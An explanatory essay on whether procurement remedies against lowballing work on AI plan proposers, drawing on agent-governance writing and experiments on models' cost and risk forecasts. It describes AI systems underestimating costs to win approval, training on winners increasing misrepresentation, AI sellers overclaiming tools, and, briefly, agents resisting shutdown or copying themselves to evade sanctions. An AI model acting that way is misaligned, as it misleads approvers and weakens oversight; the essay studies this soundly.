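# Which procurement remedies for lowballing work on AI plan proposers

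## Lowballing in contract bids and the conditions its remedies rely on

In procurement, an organisation invites outside suppliers to bid for work and picks among the offers, often largely on price. Lowballing means quoting a cost, completion time or level of risk below what the bidder's own information supports, in order to win. Buyers' remedies include performance bonds, damages, audits, records of past performance and limits on changes to a contract after award. Some AI systems now do something close to bidding when they draw up a plan, with an estimate of cost, time or risk, and a person decides whether the work goes ahead. Such a system is a plan proposer, and the person or body that decides is the approver. Whether a procurement remedy still works on a plan proposer depends on what the remedy needs from the bidder, which varies a good deal between remedies.

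### How a low bid gets its money back

A contractor that quotes 70 for work it expects to cost 100 will lose 30 unless it can recover the difference later. US federal buyers call this strategy buying-in. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026), a bidder buys in when it offers a price below its anticipated costs and expects to recover the loss afterwards, either by raising the contract amount (for example, through unnecessary or overpriced change orders) or by winning follow-on contracts at inflated prices. The rule has so far survived a rewrite of the regulation. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 3*, told buyers at the General Services Administration, a large federal purchasing agency, that every subpart of Part 3, which contains the rule, would stay, though his memorandum does not mention buying-in by name.

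A change order is an agreed alteration to a contract's scope, price or schedule after award. Most large jobs need some because nobody can specify everything in advance, so a contractor who planned on them can easily hide it. The contractor's leverage comes from hold-up, which means extracting better terms once the other side would lose by switching. A buyer with a half-built bridge will usually overpay for a change rather than look for a new builder.

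The American definition of lowballing depends on what the bidder anticipated when it made the offer. An underestimate is any estimate that turns out too low, and lowballing is a deliberate underestimate. The buyer sees the same quote of 70 and bill of 100 whether or not the underestimate was deliberate.

*Managing risky bids* (Engel, Ganuza and colleagues, 2006) gives three reasons why suppliers bid below what a project may cost them. The first is the winner's curse, in which many firms estimate the same uncertain cost and the lowest bid tends to come from the firm that underestimated it most. The second is that the supplier expects to renegotiate once it has become expensive to replace. The third is that a supplier close to bankruptcy may gamble on a low bid, since it can shut down if costs run high, which limits its losses but not its gains. The winner's curse is an honest mistake, while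 the other two are deliberate. Only bidding on renegotiation fits the American definition of buying-in, because a supplier gambling on bankruptcy doesn't expect to recover its losses from anyone. The paper reports that more than 80,000 US contractors went bankrupt between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects with liabilities above $21 billion. These figures cover every kind of failure, so they don't show how many of those firms had bid low on purpose.

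There is better evidence that bidders anticipate contract changes, though not all of it points towards low bids. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) studied highway paving contracts and found that bidders respond strategically to gaps in the contract. It also found that adaptation costs, the costs that renegotiation imposes, account for 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. Because changes cost the contractor money too, a contractor who expects them may bid higher. A lowballer can therefore count on recovering only the extra payment minus these costs.

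### A coding agent's plan as a bid

The software company Factory sells a coding agent called Droid, whose Missions feature handles large programming jobs. The user describes a goal, and Droid asks clarifying questions, probes for constraints and builds a plan, a set of software features grouped into milestones. Once the user approves the plan, an orchestrating agent manages the work, and validation workers check it at the end of each milestone. Droid is the plan proposer, the user is the approver, and Factory is the provider, the company that supplies or operates the AI system. The executor, which carries out the approved plan, is part of the same product, so the proposer's side also gets the work.

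Factory's documentation page *Planning & Validation* gives a formula for a plan's rough cost, in which the number of worker runs is about the number of features plus twice the number of milestones. A plan with twelve features in three milestones comes to eighteen runs. The formula assumes that validation passes the first time, and Factory calls the result "a floor rather than a ceiling", since validation may find problems and the orchestrator can add fix features during execution. If each of the three milestones needed two fixes and one more round of validation, the total would be thirty runs, two-thirds over the estimate.

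Factory tells users which way the figure errs, so publishing it is not lowballing. The figure is still much like a construction bid, because it is low when the user chooses and extra work appears after approval. A proposer would be lowballing if it had grounds to expect thirty runs, such as a record of similar jobs, but proposed eighteen to get the plan approved. The user's bill would look the same if the low number were an honest mistake.

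### When a low bid pays

Take a fixed price first, so that the bidder receives what it quoted plus whatever it recovers later. Lowballing then pays when

b + R − c > q × (min(P, W) + V)

On the left, b is the bid, R is the money recovered through later changes and c is the expected cost of the work. On the right, q is the chance that the buyer catches the bidder, P is the penalty, W is the bidder's assets and V is the value of the future work it would lose. The penalty counts only up to W because nobody can collect more than the bidder has. This cap on what a bidder can be made to pay, set by its assets or by law, is called limited liability. The condition is simplified in that it assumes the bidder is indifferent to risk and that an honest bid would earn roughly nothing, which is about right where competition is stiff.

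Suppose a contractor bids 70 for work that costs 100 and later recovers another 50, for a gain of 20. If the buyer catches half of all lowballers, the contractor is deterred only if its assets at risk plus the value of its future work exceed 40. A contractor with assets of 10 and no prospect of further contracts has an expected loss of 5, so it lowballs whether the stated penalty is 100 or 10,000. If it also stood to lose future work worth 35, its expected loss would be 22.5, which is enough to deter it.

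The buyer can also reduce R and leave the right side unchanged. If the bidder recovers nothing, it loses 30 on the job, so the buyer needs no other deterrent. Much of the American rule on buying-in works this way. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-2 General* requires the contracting officer to make sure that the contractor does not recover its losses through the pricing of change orders or follow-on contracts. The officer should also seek a price commitment for as much of the whole programme as is practical, either through a multiyear contract priced only as a total or through options for further quantities at prices the bidder sets at the start. Texas took a blunter approach. De Silva, Dunne and colleagues (2015), who studied bidding there, note that the state sharply reduced its spending on change orders from the mid-2000s.

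The claim that a bidder with no recovery needs no deterring assumes that the bidder pays the full cost of the work, which the gambler from the bankruptcy case may not do. *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003) models firms that can walk away from a job. For example, if a job is equally likely to cost 60 or 140, the paper's formula has a firm with assets of 10 bidding 70. If the job costs 60, the firm makes 10. If it costs 140, the firm closes and loses its 10, leaving the buyer with an unfinished job that costs 140. The firm therefore breaks even on a bid 30 below the expected cost of 100, without any change orders. A firm with assets of 40 or more would have to absorb the overrun itself, so it bids 100. For firms that can walk away, c has to stand for the cost the bidder expects to bear, which can be well below the cost of the work.

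### Payment by the token

Providers of coding agents mostly charge by the token, the unit of text used to meter language models, rather than a fixed price. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard complaints, that users do not know the final cost until the task ends and that they pay even if it fails.

Metering changes the condition more than it may seem to. If a plan quotes 70 and the work takes 100, the user pays 100. The proposer's side recovers the whole shortfall automatically, with no change order and no haggling over one. The terms b, R and c cancel, and the left side is simply the benefit of winning approval. Call it B:

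B > q × (min(P, W) + V)

For the provider, B is the margin on the tokens it sells. For the AI system itself, B is harder to identify, and may be only a tendency, left over from training, towards plans that people approve. B could easily be smaller than the gain of 20 in the construction example, in which case a small stake would outweigh it. If B is 2 and the buyer catches half of all lowballers, a proposer with 5 to lose does better by quoting honestly. But if a proposer has no assets and no future work, W = V = 0 and the right side is zero, so raising the penalty or the chance of catching it does not deter it. Under a fixed price, a low quote also loses money unless the bidder recovers the shortfall, and metering removes that deterrent.

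W and V are zero only if the bidder is the AI system rather than the company that provides it, because the company has assets and customers. Much of the disagreement over AI proposers is about whether a remedy is meant to influence the system or the company.

Some providers could restore the check on lowballing by quoting a fixed price per task and paying for overruns themselves, but Bai and colleagues doubt that pricing wholly in advance is workable yet. They ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each, and the most expensive run on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used thirty times as many tokens as another on the same problem. The models also underestimated their own usage when asked to predict it beforehand. The newest of the eight were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so current systems may vary less. Based on these results,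 Bai and colleagues expect billing by consumption to remain the most practical option for now.

A spending cap only partly solves the problem. It stops the bill at 70, but the work is unfinished, and the approver has to choose between paying another 30 and writing off the 70 already spent. This is a mild form of hold-up, even if the low estimate was an honest error.

### Four jobs and five conditions

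A remedy for lowballing can do one or more of the following: deter the bidder from quoting low, screen out weak bidders before award, compensate the buyer after a failure, or inform the buyer about what such work actually costs. Only deterrence needs a bidder that responds to loss. A screen can exclude a weak bidder that is indifferent to losing the contract. Compensation reaches the buyer even if the bidder learns nothing from paying it, and a record of actual costs improves the buyer's next decision however the bidder responds.

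A procurement remedy often does several jobs, and similar remedies can do different jobs. A performance bond is a third party's promise to pay, or to finish the work, if the contractor fails. Calveras and colleagues compare it with a letter of credit, under which a bank pays the buyer out of assets that the contractor has pledged. Both compensate the buyer, but only the bond also screens contractors, because the company that issues it has its own money at stake and so examines the contractor first. The bank already holds the contractor's assets and has no reason to do so.

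The table groups the main remedies by the condition each relies on. This grouping and the division into four jobs are proposals for comparing human and AI bidders, not standard categories of procurement law.

| Condition | Remedies that rely on it | Term they act on | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability: a court can make the bidder pay or perform | Damages; binding prices for the whole programme | P, R | Deter, compensate |
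| Repeated dealings: the bidder wants more work from buyers who remember | Past-performance records; exclusion from later bidding | V | Deter, screen, inform |
| Ex post cost verification: the buyer can measure the real cost afterwards and compare it with the estimate | Audits; payment for changes only at proven cost | q, R | Inform; deter, if a penalty or a refusal to pay follows |
| Bidder capital: the bidder has money to lose, or can satisfy a guarantor | Performance bonds; letters of credit | W | Deter, compensate; bonds also screen |
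| None of these | The buyer's own estimate; comparison with rival bids; a ceiling on total spending | Mostly none, as they act on the approver's choice | Inform, screen; a ceiling also deters where the bidder bears the shortfall |

Some remedies need more than one condition. Damages need a court and a bidder with assets to collect, so P and W appear together in the formula. Past-performance records need repeated dealings and a persistent identity, meaning a name or record that the bidder cannot easily discard and replace. Calveras and colleagues remark that construction firms close and reopen easily because they can subcontract everything.

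Remedies in the last row require the least of the bidder, but a bidder can get round some of them by reacting to them. Calveras and colleagues describe a rule, in use at the time in Belgium, Greece, Italy and Spain, that excluded any bid too far below the average or below the second-lowest bid. They argue that it probably fails, since a firm near bankruptcy can raise its bid just enough to pass for a healthy one. An AI proposer whose low figures come from error would not make this adjustment, so the same rule might catch it more reliably.

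Metering weakens deterrence but makes verification easy. The provider has to count the tokens to bill for them, so the approver can compare the total with the estimate as soon as the job ends. The approver can then see that a plan quoted at 70 cost 100, but not whether the proposer had grounds to expect 100. That would have to be established to penalize lowballing, but not to correct the next quote.

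## Three views on whether the remedies apply to AI proposers

Writers on AI agents disagree about whether remedies like these can work on AI systems. The law professor Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), doubts that the usual tools for controlling human agents will work on AI agents. Others expect the law to influence AI systems through the companies behind them, or through assets set aside in the systems' names. Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposes dividing the work among many systems, so that less depends on punishing any one of them. These writers discuss AI agents in general, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to low estimates.

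### Why the usual tools may fail

Kolt starts from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about what goes wrong when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) that knows more and has its own interests. The standard remedies are incentive design, which sets rewards and penalties before the work begins, monitoring, which checks the work as it happens, and enforcement, which imposes consequences afterwards. He argues that economists and lawyers developed all three for human beings.

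Incentives work only on an agent that wants something. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. A fine gives a system that doesn't care about money no reason to change its estimate. A developer might be able to make a system care about money, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. He cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program with its own resources to protect would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. A plan proposer that cared about money would have a reason to avoid the fine, but also a new reason to win approval with a low quote.

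Incentives may also address the wrong problem. A disloyal human agent can usually do the job properly but chooses not to, whereas an AI agent often fails because it can't handle an unfamiliar task. Kolt's example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information about company policy when an unusual case comes up. A plan proposer that quotes eighteen worker runs for a job that takes thirty may likewise have never learned how often validation fails. A fine would not teach it this, though a record of past jobs might.

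Monitoring is hard even with people, because principals often hire agents for work they lack the skill to judge. Kolt expects AI agents to be harder to monitor, since they can act faster and in more places than a person can follow and may take unpredicted steps. Other AI systems could monitor them, but those systems may fail in the same ways. This objection is weaker for metered costs than for conduct in general, and Kolt himself notes that AI agents can keep detailed records automatically.

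Detecting intent is harder than measuring cost. Developers can read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. If the agent forecast thirty runs there but quoted eighteen in its plan, an approver who saw the reasoning would have good evidence of lowballing. The absence of such a forecast would prove little because, as Kolt warns, the written reasoning may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

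Enforcement means ending the relationship, imposing legal penalties or relying on informal sanctions such as a bad reputation. Ending the relationship halfway through an important job is expensive, for much the same reason that replacing a builder is. Legal penalties and informal sanctions have no obvious effect on a system that doesn't value money, freedom or its reputation. Designers could try to make it value its freedom, but that would give it a reason to resist being switched off, which is the only sanction that works regardless of what it values.

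Kolt describes the evidence that current agents pursue their own interests as limited but growing. If it keeps growing, the claim that they have nothing to deter will weaken. He still recommends dividing liability for the harm an agent causes among those who design, operate and use it, according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He argues that dividing liability by blame would work less well, since a company could disclaim responsibility by pointing to its system's autonomy.

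For a low estimate, those two tests mostly point to the provider, which has money, can see how earlier jobs turned out and can change how the system estimates. Kolt also observes that private, for-profit companies develop the most advanced agents, and that these agents do not by default show users the loyalty the law expects of a human agent. A provider that earns a margin on every token gains when a plan is approved, whether or not its model has any interests.

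### Reaching the system through its provider

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, ask which existing American rules would apply to agents built on large language models. Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective design or an inadequate warning, usually without proof of carelessness. A principal may be liable for negligent selection if it chose an agent carelessly, and for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor the agent reasonably. Under vicarious liability, a principal is liable for harm its agent causes in the course of the agent's work. Software resembles both a product and a service, and Gabison and Xian suggest that the rules for services may fit better as agents become more autonomous.

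In this scheme the principal is often the user, so some of the rules fit lowballing poorly. If an approver carelessly accepted an agent whose low estimate of risk led to an injury, the injured person might sue the approver for negligent selection. That claim doesn't help an approver whose own bill came out too high. Contracts are more useful in that case. Gabison and Xian note that users may be unable to spot or fix a defect, which is a reason to make the provider pay, but that the provider cannot anticipate every use and will resist open-ended liability. They want users and providers to divide the risk by contract, once legislatures and courts have clarified who bears it by default.

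Such a contract could work without the AI system caring about money, because the loss falls on a company that responds to losses and controls the estimate. Suppose the provider must pay for anything beyond one and a half times the estimate. The user's limit on the eighteen-run plan is then twenty-seven runs, so if the job takes thirty, the provider pays for three. A provider that keeps losing money this way can add an allowance for failed validation, retrain its model or show users what similar jobs have cost. The contract also partly answers Kolt's point about competence, because it requires no proof of motive and rewards the provider for improving the system's estimates. But the provider could also pad every quote, and the approver would then have to rely on competition to keep quotes down.

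Some systems may have no identifiable company behind them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers a system that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running after its owner dies. Even an owner who is easy to find may argue that they didn't control or foresee what the system did. The paper proposes giving some systems some of a person's legal duties, without first deciding whether the systems are conscious. It compares this with maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship to satisfy a claim when its owners are out of reach. An AI system could similarly have registered capital, an escrow account or insurance to cover the damage it does.

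Leibo and colleagues draw on Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, and that giving them property would make them deterrable. In the condition for lowballing, this would raise W, the bidder's assets, above zero, so in theory even a modest deposit could outweigh a small gain from approval. But Oliver's objection applies because owning property also creates the conflict of interest, though a deposit could still compensate the approver.

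Leibo and colleagues see uses for sanctions besides deterrence. A sanction can also take a faulty system out of operation or give it corrective feedback to learn from. Neither use requires the system to fear loss, though feedback does require somebody to adjust the system in response. The larger difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes open another to escape its debts. They suggest that the few companies that train the underlying models could help by checking the credentials of the agents that run on them.

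### Dividing the work among several systems

Drexler objects to the picture of a single agent that both plans and acts in pursuit of its own goals. In his alternative, an "open agency", a person prompts several generative models with a goal, and they return a variety of plans. Systems independent of those models compare and criticise them. Drexler specifies in a March 2023 follow-up, *Role Architectures*, that people choose among the plans. Agents with narrow tasks then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within limits on time and money, while independent monitors check the results and guide revisions.

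One capable model could fill several of these roles. Dividing the work this way suits projects like building a factory or developing a drug, which already require many skills over a long period. Drexler sees no need for it in driving a car.

He argues in part that language models have no inherent goals. A proposer can write a long-term plan in one short session, and the process discards most of the plans it generates, so no proposer has a contract to win. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) traces intuitions about intelligence to people having known only intelligences that came from biological evolution. Jack Clark's *Import AI 441* (January 2026) reports on Drexler's continuing effort to shift attention from single systems to an ecology of them.

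The other part of the case holds even if some of the systems behave badly. *Role Architectures* describes a fault-tolerant arrangement in which no single proposal carries high stakes and people can review the work as it proceeds. For lowballing, this means that a proposer with no share in the execution does not profit from a shortfall, and the executor's budget limits how much anyone can recover. A critic only has to notice that an estimate of eighteen runs assumes validation never fails, without establishing why the proposer assumed it.

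Drexler allows that something like a motive can arise without intent. He notes in *Role Architectures* that people keep and spread the systems whose results appeal to them, which favours appealing behaviour, and a low estimate is appealing. He adds that training on human feedback could give a model strong, possibly perverse preferences of its own.

Asking for many plans also brings back the winner's curse. Suppose several proposers honestly estimate a job that will cost 100, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of five estimates will average about 88, and the lowest of ten about 85. An approver who picks the plan with the lowest estimate will usually get an underestimate even though nobody has lowballed, and asking more proposers will make it worse on average. If the proposers are copies of one model, their errors will tend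 to be similar, so all the estimates may be too low without the lowest one standing out.

Commenters on Drexler's post doubted that separating the parts would make the whole safe. One argued that a system can drift in a bad direction even if every component is well behaved, as when decent people work in a corporation that does harm, and that systems with many parts can be very hard to steer towards new goals. Another expected intense pressure within an open agency for a larger budget. A defender of the model answered that every deception leaves a record in a log, that ten or twenty other agents would be answering the same question, and that people will stop using a model once they catch it lying. The objector replied that this dealt with lying by individual agents, but the worry was about the system as a whole.

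The defender's answer amounts to keeping a past-performance record and excluding offenders, which requires people to check the log and alternatives to be readily available. The defender also estimated that so much cross-checking would take ten to twenty times as much hardware, which might be worthwhile for a factory but hardly for a small programming job.

Another commenter calculated that people convey little about their preferences by choosing among proposals, since choosing one of N options conveys at most log₂ N bits. The commenter assumed that nobody could read more than about four billion proposals, or roughly 2³². The choice would then convey at most 32 bits, or four bytes, while one detailed proposal contains kilobytes. An approver who picks from four plans conveys at most two bits. Choosing a plan priced at 70 over one priced at 100 doesn't reveal whether the price or the design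 was decisive, or whether 100 would have been acceptable. A developer who trained proposers on such choices might just teach them that low prices win.

The commenter's remedy was to show people two plans at a time and ask which is better. That would yield two billion bits from the same four billion proposals. The calculation leaves out the approver's original request, which in Drexler's model can include goals, a budget and a rough sketch of the plan. It is still a good reason not to expect selection to account for most of the approver's influence on the plan.

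Another objection was that a single agent can also write out its plan and work within a budget. That seems right, so a spending limit is not a reason to divide the roles. Dividing them adds independence among proposers, critics and executors, but the same commenter noted that nothing in the proposal rules out collusion between them. They may also share an owner, as Droid's planner and validation workers do, in which case the owner still gains from winning approval.

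### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, some of which evidence could settle.

- Do low estimates come from error or from strategy? If they are mostly errors, Kolt is right that punishing the system misses the point, and critics or better records should help a good deal. A strategic proposer is harder for critics to deal with, because it may learn what they overlook. The refund contract works in either case, provided that the provider can find the cause.
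- What can the bidder lose? Kolt sees little that an AI system would mind losing. Gabison and Xian look to the assets of companies and users, and Leibo and colleagues would create assets for the system itself. Under Drexler's arrangement the proposer needs to lose very little, because it also gains very little.
- Is there a future to protect? A model that runs for one session has no later jobs to worry about, but its provider probably does. An agent with a long memory and a persistent identity falls somewhere in between, and it isn't obvious that it would value its next job as a contractor does.
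- Can the approver see the true cost? Refunds depend on this, and critics need figures from past jobs. Token counts make it easy for computing costs. Risk is much harder, because if a plan quotes a 5 percent chance of failure and the real chance is 10 percent, the gap over twenty jobs is between one expected failure and two.
- Who gains when the plan changes? Drexler treats revision as a means of control, since it lets people correct a plan as results come in. In construction, change orders are how the lowballer gets its money back. A revision can be either, depending largely on whether the party that asks for it also profits from the extra work.

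## Whether AI proposers underestimate costs, and why

Whether it makes sense to punish a plan proposer depends partly on why its estimates are low. The proposer may have misjudged the work, or the selection process may have favored a proposal that happened to underestimate costs (the winner's curse). Only a deliberate underestimate is lowballing. There is good evidence that AI systems underestimate their own computing costs by mistake. The evidence that they would do it on purpose is indirect and comes mostly from experiments on other kinds of claims.

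### Forecasts with nothing to gain

Bai and colleagues, whose repeated runs showed how much token use varies, also asked each of their eight models to forecast its own use before starting. The agent could read the code and run the existing tests, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The researchers compared three forecasts per model on each of the 500 problems with the average of the four real runs. The best correlation was 0.39 (1 would be a perfect match in pattern, 0 no relationship), for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of output tokens, the text a model writes. Most models predicted input tokens, the text a model reads, less well. All eight tended to underestimate their token use.

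No rival was bidding and nobody was choosing among the forecasts, so a model gained nothing from a low number. This suggests the underestimates were errors, but the prompt might have caused them. Its worked example ended in an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, and the models could have stayed close to that figure. Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the example on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which still followed the instructions when most of the others did not. The underestimates got worse, and the correlations dropped to between 0.12 and 0.21.

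The way agents use tokens helps explain why an honest forecast comes out low. On every round, the agent sends the model the whole conversation so far. If each round adds 5,000 tokens, twenty rounds consume 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 1.05 million input tokens, and thirty rounds consume about 2.3 million. A forecaster that expects twenty rounds when the job takes thirty misses a third of the rounds but more than half of the tokens. Even a forecaster that gets the average number of rounds right will come in low on average. If a job is equally likely to take ten rounds or thirty, it consumes 1.3 million tokens on average, but a forecast based on twenty rounds gives 1.05 million. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed, so the shortfall in money is smaller than the shortfall in tokens.

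An approver would struggle to catch these errors by judging how hard the task looks. Expert programmers' estimates of how long each problem would take a person correlated only modestly with the tokens used (rank correlation 0.32). About 7 percent of the problems they rated at under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average problem they rated at over an hour.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested forecasts of risk as well as cost. It used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software with tests that show whether a fix works. Six models read each task and estimated their chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens they would use. The study compared these estimates with actual runs.

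| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
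| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |

In these tests, all six models underestimated their token use, and so their computing costs, but only Gemini underestimated its risk of failure. The other five overestimated theirs, GPT-5.2 by 17 percentage points. Only the two Claude models forecast success more accurately than if they had predicted the average pass rate for every task.

Fradkin and Krishnan give the median ratio of forecast to actual tokens as 0.02, which would make a typical forecast fifty times too low. That seems inconsistent with their own table, where the worst ratio, Gemini's, is about 0.03 and GPT-5.2-pro's is 0.67. An appendix gives a median of 0.19, which fits the table much better. The set-up may have contributed to the errors. The models forecast from the text of the task, but in the actual runs they could open files, run tests and revise their work over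 many rounds. If a model assumed it would write a single patch, a few thousand tokens might have been a reasonable forecast. But Bai and colleagues' agents could inspect the code first and still forecast too few tokens.

### How overconfidence becomes a low bid

The auctions in the last column of the table were simulations. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each model's bid from its two forecasts, using the price at which it would expect to break even. The contract pays only if the work succeeds, the bidder pays for its tokens either way, and a failure costs it a penalty. If p is the stated chance of success, the break-even bid is

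(token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

Suppose the tokens cost $0.10 and the penalty for failure is $2, the figure used in the simulation. A bidder that states a success probability of p = 0.80 must bid (0.10 + 0.40) / 0.80, or $0.625, to break even. A bidder that states p = 0.93 calculates its break-even bid as (0.10 + 0.14) / 0.93, or about $0.258. If both would really succeed 80 percent of the time, the second bids less than half of what it needs, solely because it is overconfident. Underestimating token costs matters less in this example, since a bidder that states p = 0.80 and forecasts a token cost of $0.01 instead of $0.10 still bids about $0.51.

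Each auction compared one model's bid with a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, which the simulation drew at random between $0 and $1. The model won if its bid was lower. In the example, the bid of $0.625 would win about 37 percent of the time and the bid of $0.258 about 74 percent. The payment did not depend on the bid, so bidding below the true break-even price could not raise a model's profit. The models also did not choose their bids, so Gemini's low bids cannot have been a strategy.

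Gemini won 84.6 percent of its auctions and earned the largest realised profit, $0.303 per task against $0.080 for Claude Opus 4.5. The profit figure is hard to reproduce, so it does not establish that overconfidence is profitable. If Gemini's wins had nothing to do with which tasks it could solve, it would have won and then failed in about 16 percent of auctions, and paid about $0.33 per task in penalties. Its income could not have exceeded about $0.40 per task, its success rate times the average reserve of $0.50, which leaves a profit of less than $0.08. Either Gemini tended to lose the auctions for tasks it would have failed, which is unlikely given how poorly it forecast success, or the calculation of realised profit did not include the full penalty.

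Because these auctions had no rival bidders, they can't show an overconfident bidder displacing a better one. Fradkin and Krishnan came closer in a separate experiment, where the six models competed for 50 of the tasks. Each model named a price and a chance of success, and a scoring rule chose the winner. The market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in a rerun under nominally the same conditions. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more often and performed poorly. They also say that differences of this size are within the noise of such a small test, so the result illustrates selection more than it measures it.

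To guard against overconfidence, the scoring rule made the penalty for failure grow with the bidder's stated chance of success, p, in proportion to 0.5 + p. But the score multiplied that penalty by the stated chance of failure, 1 − p, so the product fell from 0.26 at p = 0.80 to 0.10 at p = 0.93. An overconfident bidder therefore faced a larger penalty if it failed but still looked better when the rule picked a winner. This shows how hard it is to correct selection using the bidder's own statements.

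Token forecasts create the same problem, even when nobody lowballs. An approver who compared the models in the table by forecast alone would choose Gemini, at 1,801 tokens, over GPT-5.2-pro, at 2,647. Gemini then used fourteen times as many tokens as GPT-5.2-pro, so the forecasts had ranked the two in the wrong order. The bill would not differ by the same factor, because token prices differ between models.

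### How competition could turn error into strategy

Honest errors become more serious if proposers learn from the plans that win. In the earlier example, the lowest of five honest estimates for a job that costs 100 averaged about 88. If the developer trains the next version on the winning plans, its estimates may centre on 88, and the lowest of five will then average about 77. Real training would probably shift the estimates less cleanly, but the proposers would still end up quoting well below cost without ever deciding to.

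It is unclear whether to call the result lowballing. If the trained model would still forecast 100 when nobody was choosing among proposals, its own information supports the higher figure, and the quote of 77 is at least very close to a lowball. If it now forecasts 77 everywhere, training has just made it a worse estimator.

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which four models of different sizes bid for each task by writing a short plan. The system uses the plan's length multiplied by the model's price per token as a proxy for the cost of the work, because earlier research found that longer plans tend to go with longer runs. It weighs this proxy against a value score, based partly on ratings by all four models, including the bidder, and provisionally selects the plan with the best balance. Any model cheaper than the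 provisional winner then sees pairs of winning and losing plans from similar past auctions, rewrites its own plan and bids again.

This allocated tasks well. Across searching and coding, it cut costs by 35 percent and use of the largest model by 52 percent, while solving slightly more tasks than the largest model alone. The smallest model's cumulative share of search tasks rose from 3.7 to 11.1 percent as the record of past auctions grew. Alazraki and colleagues do not report lowballing. The rewritten plans they describe mostly look better, with more explicit use of tools, more testing and more cross-checking of sources.

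The arrangement could still reward lowballing. A model that shortened its plan by a quarter would cut its apparent cost by a quarter, even if the work cost just as much. The ratings discourage this, since a plan with missing steps should score worse. But the memory records which plan won the auction, so a plan that won and then ran over cost could serve as an example for later bidders. Recording the actual cost as well would change what they learn from it.

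The other route, training on winners, has been tested more directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between pairs of messages. One method fine-tuned the models on the messages the audience preferred and discarded the rest. A second method also trained them to predict the audience's comments. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the outputs for false or harmful content.

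Misrepresentation in the sales pitches rose in all four comparisons. Under the first method it rose 57 percent for Qwen and 6 percent for Llama, and under the second it rose 40 percent and 14 percent. These increases were from a very low base. Qwen's rate went from 0.91 to 1.43 percent of pitches under the first method, and Llama's highest rate was 2.6 percent. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose much more, from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 percent, but it fell in Llama's. El and Zou say these problems emerged even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful.

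The result is at best suggestive about cost estimates. El and Zou did not test prices or forecasts, and an invented material could as easily be a mistake as a lie. The pattern also doesn't fit neatly with the idea that lying wins sales, because Qwen's misrepresentation rose most under the first training method, which barely improved its sales. The experiment does support the view that training on an audience's choices can make false claims more common without anyone asking for them.

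### Claims that contradict the seller's own evidence

To tell lowballing from error, an experimenter has to know what the bidder knew. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) met this condition for claims about quality. It used ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, each run beforehand to record what it could do. An AI seller then wrote each tool's description over many rounds, and AI buyers chose among the tools by reading the descriptions. The sellers were told only to get selected more often, and the prompt didn't mention rivals or honesty.

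Each seller saw a real sample of its tool's output, so the researchers could count unsupported claims and overclaims separately. Unsupported claims, a rough measure of honesty, promised a type of data that was missing from the sample. Overclaims, a rough measure of accuracy, promised data that the tool failed to return for most products or accounts, whatever the seller had seen. If a tool returned ratings for twenty of thirty products but not for the one in the sample, claiming ratings would be unsupported but not an overclaim.

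Sellers under all five models came to claim more than their tools delivered, but how much more varied widely by model, even with the same incentive and information. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the final Amazon descriptions contained an average of 4.7 unsupported claims, out of twelve possible types of data. With the other four models, the figure was at most 0.8. The Gemini sellers also copied the wording of the most popular tools until buyers could no longer tell the descriptions apart, and the share of questions that buyers got answered on Amazon fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent.

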